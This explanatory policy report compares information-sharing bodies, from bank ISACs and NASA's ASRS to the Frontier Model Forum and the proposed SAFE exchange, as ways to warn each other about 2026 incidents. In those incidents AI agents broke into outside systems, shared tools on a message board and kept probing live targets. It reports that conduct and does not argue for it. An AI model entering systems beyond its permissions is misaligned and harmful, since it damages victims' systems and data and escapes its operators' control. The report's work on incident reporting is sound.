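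The best-known example of information sharing helping an industry began in 2012, when hackers started flooding the websites of large US banks with traffic. The first banks hit described the traffic to others, which used the descriptions to prepare filters. Banks and FS-ISAC, the financial industry's information-sharing body, both credited the exchange with limiting the disruption. That is plausible, but they had helped run the exchange, and nobody can say how long the later outages would have lasted without it.

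*Helping Hands* (2022), by Xander Bouwman and colleagues, provides firmer evidence from a study of the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition. The coalition's more than 4,000 volunteers collected web addresses that criminals were using during the pandemic. The study found that the group mostly repackaged information from existing sources. Its automatic quality check also rejected many addresses that members submitted, because established security tools did not yet recognise them. Only 1.4% to 3.6% of the addresses on its blocklist were related to COVID-19.

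That small share was the valuable part, because existing abuse-detection services had already identified only 25% of the COVID-related addresses when the coalition listed them, compared with 58% of the whole list. A similar filter would be a serious mistake in an AI exchange, because in mid-July no outside database could have confirmed that a strange hostname belonged to OpenAI's test network.

Attackers can also target an exchange. In 2018 an FS-ISAC employee fell for a phishing email, and the attacker used the employee's account to send a malicious link to members. Some members noticed and raised the alarm quickly. An AI exchange holding agents' transcripts would attract more determined attackers.

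ISACs are also vulnerable to funding cuts. The ISAC for US state and local governments lost its federal funding in September 2025 and began charging for membership. The smallest members are the least able to afford the fee, and they often have no security staff of their own.

### Automated Indicator Sharing

CISA's Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) was supposed to make exchange much faster. Participants connect their computers to a government server, which distributes each participant's indicators to the others. Congress required such a system in the 2015 information-sharing act.

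In September 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, reported that the number of AIS participants fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, a drop of 56%. The number of indicators shared fell by 93%, so there were about a sixth as many indicators per participant in 2022 as in 2020.

The number of indicators fell mainly because one federal agency, a key contributor, stopped sharing them over security concerns about moving data into AIS. The inspector general also found that CISA had no strategy for recruiting or keeping participants. CISA could not say what AIS cost because it did not track the spending separately. In earlier reviews, participants had complained that indicators arrived with too little context to be useful.

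An AI exchange could easily repeat these problems. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so the exchange could lose much of its information if one withdrew. Context would matter even more than it did for AIS. Another developer could not have learned from a network address alone that the July agents were sharing tools on a message board.

### Aviation's confidential reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

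The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a programme for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots hesitated to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so the FAA asked NASA, which does not regulate them, to collect the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in 1976 and has received more than two million reports.

An aviation worker, such as a pilot, controller or mechanic, fills in a form with their name on a detachable strip. An analyst reads the report and may call the person with questions. NASA then returns the strip as proof of filing, removes identifying details and adds the report to a public database. If the report describes an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the FAA or whoever can fix it.

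FAA rules forbid the agency to use reports filed with NASA as evidence in enforcement cases, except for reports of accidents and crimes. NASA doesn't keep those two kinds of report confidential and passes them to the authorities. Separately, limited immunity spares pilots a penalty for an unintentional violation that the FAA learns about some other way, if they reported it promptly and had no other violations in the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation. Neither the evidence rule nor limited immunity protects an airline from a passenger's lawsuit.

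The reports can reveal hazards that nobody was counting, but they cannot show how common a hazard is because nobody knows how many people don't report.

Reports from AI developers would be much harder to anonymize. NASA can keep a pilot anonymous because there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but a report about 700 agents, an internal package server and an unreleased cybersecurity model would identify OpenAI to anyone in the industry, whatever else an analyst removed.

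Individual employees would be easier to protect, and ASRS was built for individuals. A member of the OpenAI team that noticed the agents' message board in May could have described it to a neutral body, which could have warned every developer to look for the same thing. For this to work, developers would have to promise not to punish employees for such reports, and the neutral body could not be part of a regulator. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, which compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, treats the choice between a regulator and another agency as one of the main decisions.

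### Why companies keep quiet

Fear of punishment is only part of why companies withhold incident reports. In *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (2003), the economists Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn showed that companies may withhold reports even when everyone would gain from sharing, because each company wants the others' information but must pay to prepare and release its own.

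Suppose Calder and Northgate each learn something useful about rogue agents this month. Writing a report costs a company $30,000 in staff time, legal review and lost secrecy. Reading the other company's report saves it $50,000. The table shows each company's gain or loss in thousands of dollars.

| | Northgate reports | Northgate stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Calder reports** | Calder +20, Northgate +20 | Calder −30, Northgate +50 |
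| **Calder stays silent** | Calder +50, Northgate −30 | 0 for both |

If Northgate reports, Calder makes $50,000 by staying silent and only $20,000 by reporting. If Northgate stays silent, Calder loses $30,000 by reporting and loses nothing by staying silent. Calder is better off silent in both cases. Northgate faces the same payoffs, so neither reports and each misses a gain of $20,000, a problem economists call free-riding.

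A $35,000 penalty for staying silent changes Calder's better choice from silence to reporting, whatever Northgate does. If Northgate reports, Calder now makes $15,000 by staying silent, down from $50,000, and $20,000 by reporting. If Northgate stays silent, Calder loses $35,000 by staying silent too and $30,000 by reporting. The penalty only has to exceed the cost of a report. If a standard form and better legal protection cut that cost to $5,000, a $6,000 penalty would be enough.

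But the penalty only works if someone notices that a report is missing. If an exchange discovers half of the missing reports, the penalty must exceed twice the cost of a report, or $60,000 in the original example. Platforms' logs would help because they can reveal an intrusion that a developer never reported.

Reciprocity can give companies a reason to share reports even without a fine for withholding them. Suppose each company shares until the other withholds a report, then stops permanently. Calder can make $50,000 once by withholding or $20,000 a month by sharing. If each exchange has a 90% chance of being followed by another, Calder can expect ten exchanges, worth $200,000. At a 60% chance, it can expect two and a half exchanges, worth $50,000, so sharing is more profitable only when the chance is above 60%.

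Two companies have good reason to share near misses every month, because regular exchanges give both something to lose if cooperation ends. Serious intrusions involving the same two companies will usually be years apart, so the threat of ending cooperation means little if they share nothing else.

The example assumes that the companies are equals with similar information, which is seldom true after an intrusion. A developer that expects a $50 million lawsuit will not disclose an incident just to keep receiving reports worth $50,000 each. Reciprocity works for routine warnings, but getting companies to disclose serious incidents requires a legal duty or a much larger penalty for withholding them.

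Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn also found that companies that share information spend less on their own security. They can still be safer, because each dollar buys more protection, but that is not guaranteed. A platform might cut its monitoring because it expects developers to warn it, which would have been a mistake in July.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The largest AI developers have had their own sharing agreement since March 2025. It covers the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit. In testimony to Congress, its executive director, Meserole (2026), listed six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that all the members signed after about a year of work with their experts and lawyers.

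The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists what the agreement covers. Members can share weaknesses in models, such as ways around their safeguards, and threats from people trying to steal or manipulate a model. They can also share "capabilities of concern", which include offensive hacking and models acting autonomously. An agent that breaks into a platform fits best under capabilities, though a reader could take that category to cover only what a model is able to do, and not actual incidents.

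Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 says members had used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) and safety protocols. A blog post titled *Frontier Model Forum*, citing Bloomberg, says OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed in April to share ways of detecting Chinese attempts to copy their models. The companies had a commercial interest in that exchange, so it is weak evidence that they would report embarrassing incidents to each other.

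The Frontier Model Forum's full agreement is not public, as a commenter complained in *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, so outsiders cannot check much of the arrangement, including whether a member that withholds a report faces any penalty. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and legal protections, and suggested learning from cybersecurity, where sharing is more mature.

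Amazon, Google and Microsoft host other companies' models on their cloud services, but they belong to the Forum because they also develop AI. Hugging Face and Modal are not members.

### MITRE, the planned AI-ISAC and incident databases

MITRE, a US non-profit that runs research centres for the government, opened its AI Incident Sharing service in October 2024. Anyone, including a hosting platform, can submit an incident online, and MITRE removes identifying details before giving the data to a trusted group of contributors. The launch partners included Microsoft, CrowdStrike, JPMorgan Chase and FS-ISAC. There is little public evidence of how many companies use the service.

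The US government has planned a larger exchange. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House's cyber director, Homeland Security and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation were to establish an AI-ISAC together, according to Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, a CISA official described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and knew of no completion date (Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026)). The center does not appear to have launched since.

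Another organisation already uses the name AI-ISAC. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced an October 2025 opening and promised a secure sharing system with response tools available around the clock. A platform looking for help during an attack could easily confuse this organisation with the centre that the White House ordered.

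IT-ISAC, the existing ISAC for technology companies, doubts that a new one is necessary. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* welcomes the government's interest but favours using the centres that companies already belong to. That would be quicker, since members have spent years learning to trust each other's reports. But existing ISACs mostly look for human attackers, and their members would need access to developers' transcripts to recognise a rogue agent.

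Public databases of AI incidents rely on press reports. The AI Incident Database, online since 2020, lists more than 1,000 incidents. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors group the press reports about it. The OECD runs a monitor that finds incidents in the news automatically. Researchers can use both to look for patterns, but platforms can't learn from either about an incident that journalists haven't heard of, and the Medicare breach stayed out of the news for three months.

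### SAFE

In August 2026, the Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) introduced the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), for sharing findings about rogue agents. Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia, Red Hat and other members of Nvidia's Open Secure AI Alliance drafted the proposal, and one of them had been a victim of that summer's incidents. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that supports open-source software, now runs the alliance.

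The draft covers many of the gaps in the older bodies. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report incidents in which an AI system:

- enters or exploits somebody else's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that it has no permission

Members would also report some near misses and preserve prompts, agent traces, tool calls and records of permissions. A member could not excuse itself by saying that its agent had treated the target as a simulation. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs expects reports of near misses to be the most valuable, because an agent's failed attempt to get past a boundary "never gets published" (Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*).

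Cybersecurity Dive reported that members would tell affected organisations as soon as possible, and customers within 72 hours of a credible data exposure. They would report confidentially to SAFE within four business days, publish preliminary findings within 30 days where appropriate, and describe their repairs within 90 days.

A reporting deadline of four business days is too slow for joining two investigations. If Hugging Face's four days had started on Monday 13 July, its report would have been due on Friday 17 July, a day after it disclosed the incident publicly. SAFE should ask members for a list of indicators on the first day and a fuller report later.

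The alliance compares SAFE to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), but the comparison is loose. The Linux Foundation describes ASRS as a response to flight accidents, which ASRS excludes. An Nvidia executive told Axios that the software around an agent could serve as its flight recorder, but flight recorders are used by accident investigators. ASRS analysts work mostly from written reports.

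More importantly, SAFE has no equivalent of NASA's limited immunity. TinyFish's *flight recorders without immunity* points out that the draft leaves the legal rights of regulators and affected parties intact, so a plaintiff could demand the records members preserve. Nvidia's Julien Soriano told Axios there had been "very little pushback" from companies, which is encouraging, but the companies with the most to lose have not joined.

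Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026) reported in October that the alliance listed more than 100 companies, including Hugging Face, Mistral and Microsoft, but not OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. Those are the four developers whose models entered outside systems during tests in 2026. Asked why OpenAI was missing, Nvidia's Mark Weatherford said hundreds of companies were waiting for the Linux Foundation to vet them, but he did not say whether OpenAI was one of them.

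SAFE was still a draft proposal in September, when the Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* invited comments on it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have meanwhile been planning their own body, an independent Standards Authority for Frontier AI that could open by early 2027, according to a Hindi report from ETV Bharat (2026) citing The Information. It would mainly turn the companies' public safety promises into practical standards, so it may not handle incidents at all.

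| Body | Members | What they share | Evidence of use | Open to hosting platforms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Six large developers | Weaknesses, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | The Forum's own account, with few details | Only those that also develop frontier models |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Contributors and partner companies | Anonymised incidents | Little published | Yes |
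| US AI-ISAC | None yet | Threats to AI security | None | Undecided |
| AI Incident Database | None needed; anyone can submit | Press reports of incidents | More than 1,000 incidents listed | Yes |
| SAFE | None yet; the alliance behind it has more than 100 | Rogue-agent incidents and near misses | None; still a draft in September | Yes, and Hugging Face helped to write it |

### Whether any of them helped in 2026

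None of these bodies is publicly known to have detected a 2026 incident, identified a developer or warned a platform. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September by the AI policy research centre GovAI, attributes public knowledge of the incidents to independent researchers, government evaluators, AI firms and the companies that agents had broken into, and does not name an industry body. OpenAI and Hugging Face found their connection by contacting each other, and UK AISI reported its findings directly to OpenAI.

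The Frontier Model Forum exists to share information confidentially, so it could have passed on warnings in private. The order of events shows little sign that it did. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed intrusions in July, while Google confirmed its cases only in September. A prompt warning about Irregular's faulty test environment could have led all of the firm's clients to check their records in the same week. Google may have checked then without saying so publicly, so the dates do not show whether the Forum passed on a warning.

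Membership is the more obvious problem. In July, OpenAI belonged to an exchange that Hugging Face could not join. If SAFE opens with its current supporters, Hugging Face will be a member but OpenAI will not. Microsoft is in both groups and might pass a warning between them, but this would be awkward because it also sells OpenAI's models.

The groups could fix this without merging. The Forum's members could agree to answer search requests from any SAFE member within 12 hours, on the terms in Calder and Northgate's second clause. They would reveal only whether an address or hostname was theirs, so they would not have to show rivals their transcripts. SAFE's analysts could check each request first, to stop anyone from using the service to map a developer's internal network.

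Government could make companies more willing to take part, but US policy has recently moved the other way. The Department of Homeland Security has revived a council in which companies and officials discuss threats to critical infrastructure. The new council's charter drops the liability protections that members of the previous one had valued most, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. Timothy Laseter of the University of Virginia's business school told Buie-Moltz (2026), in *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, that the worst outcome would be companies hiding flaws because a report might automatically bring punishment or a shutdown. His colleague Chris Parker compared AI incidents to product recalls, where the manufacturer may be the only one who knows about a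 defect. US law requires car makers to report a safety defect within five working days of identifying it, whether or not they belong to an industry body.
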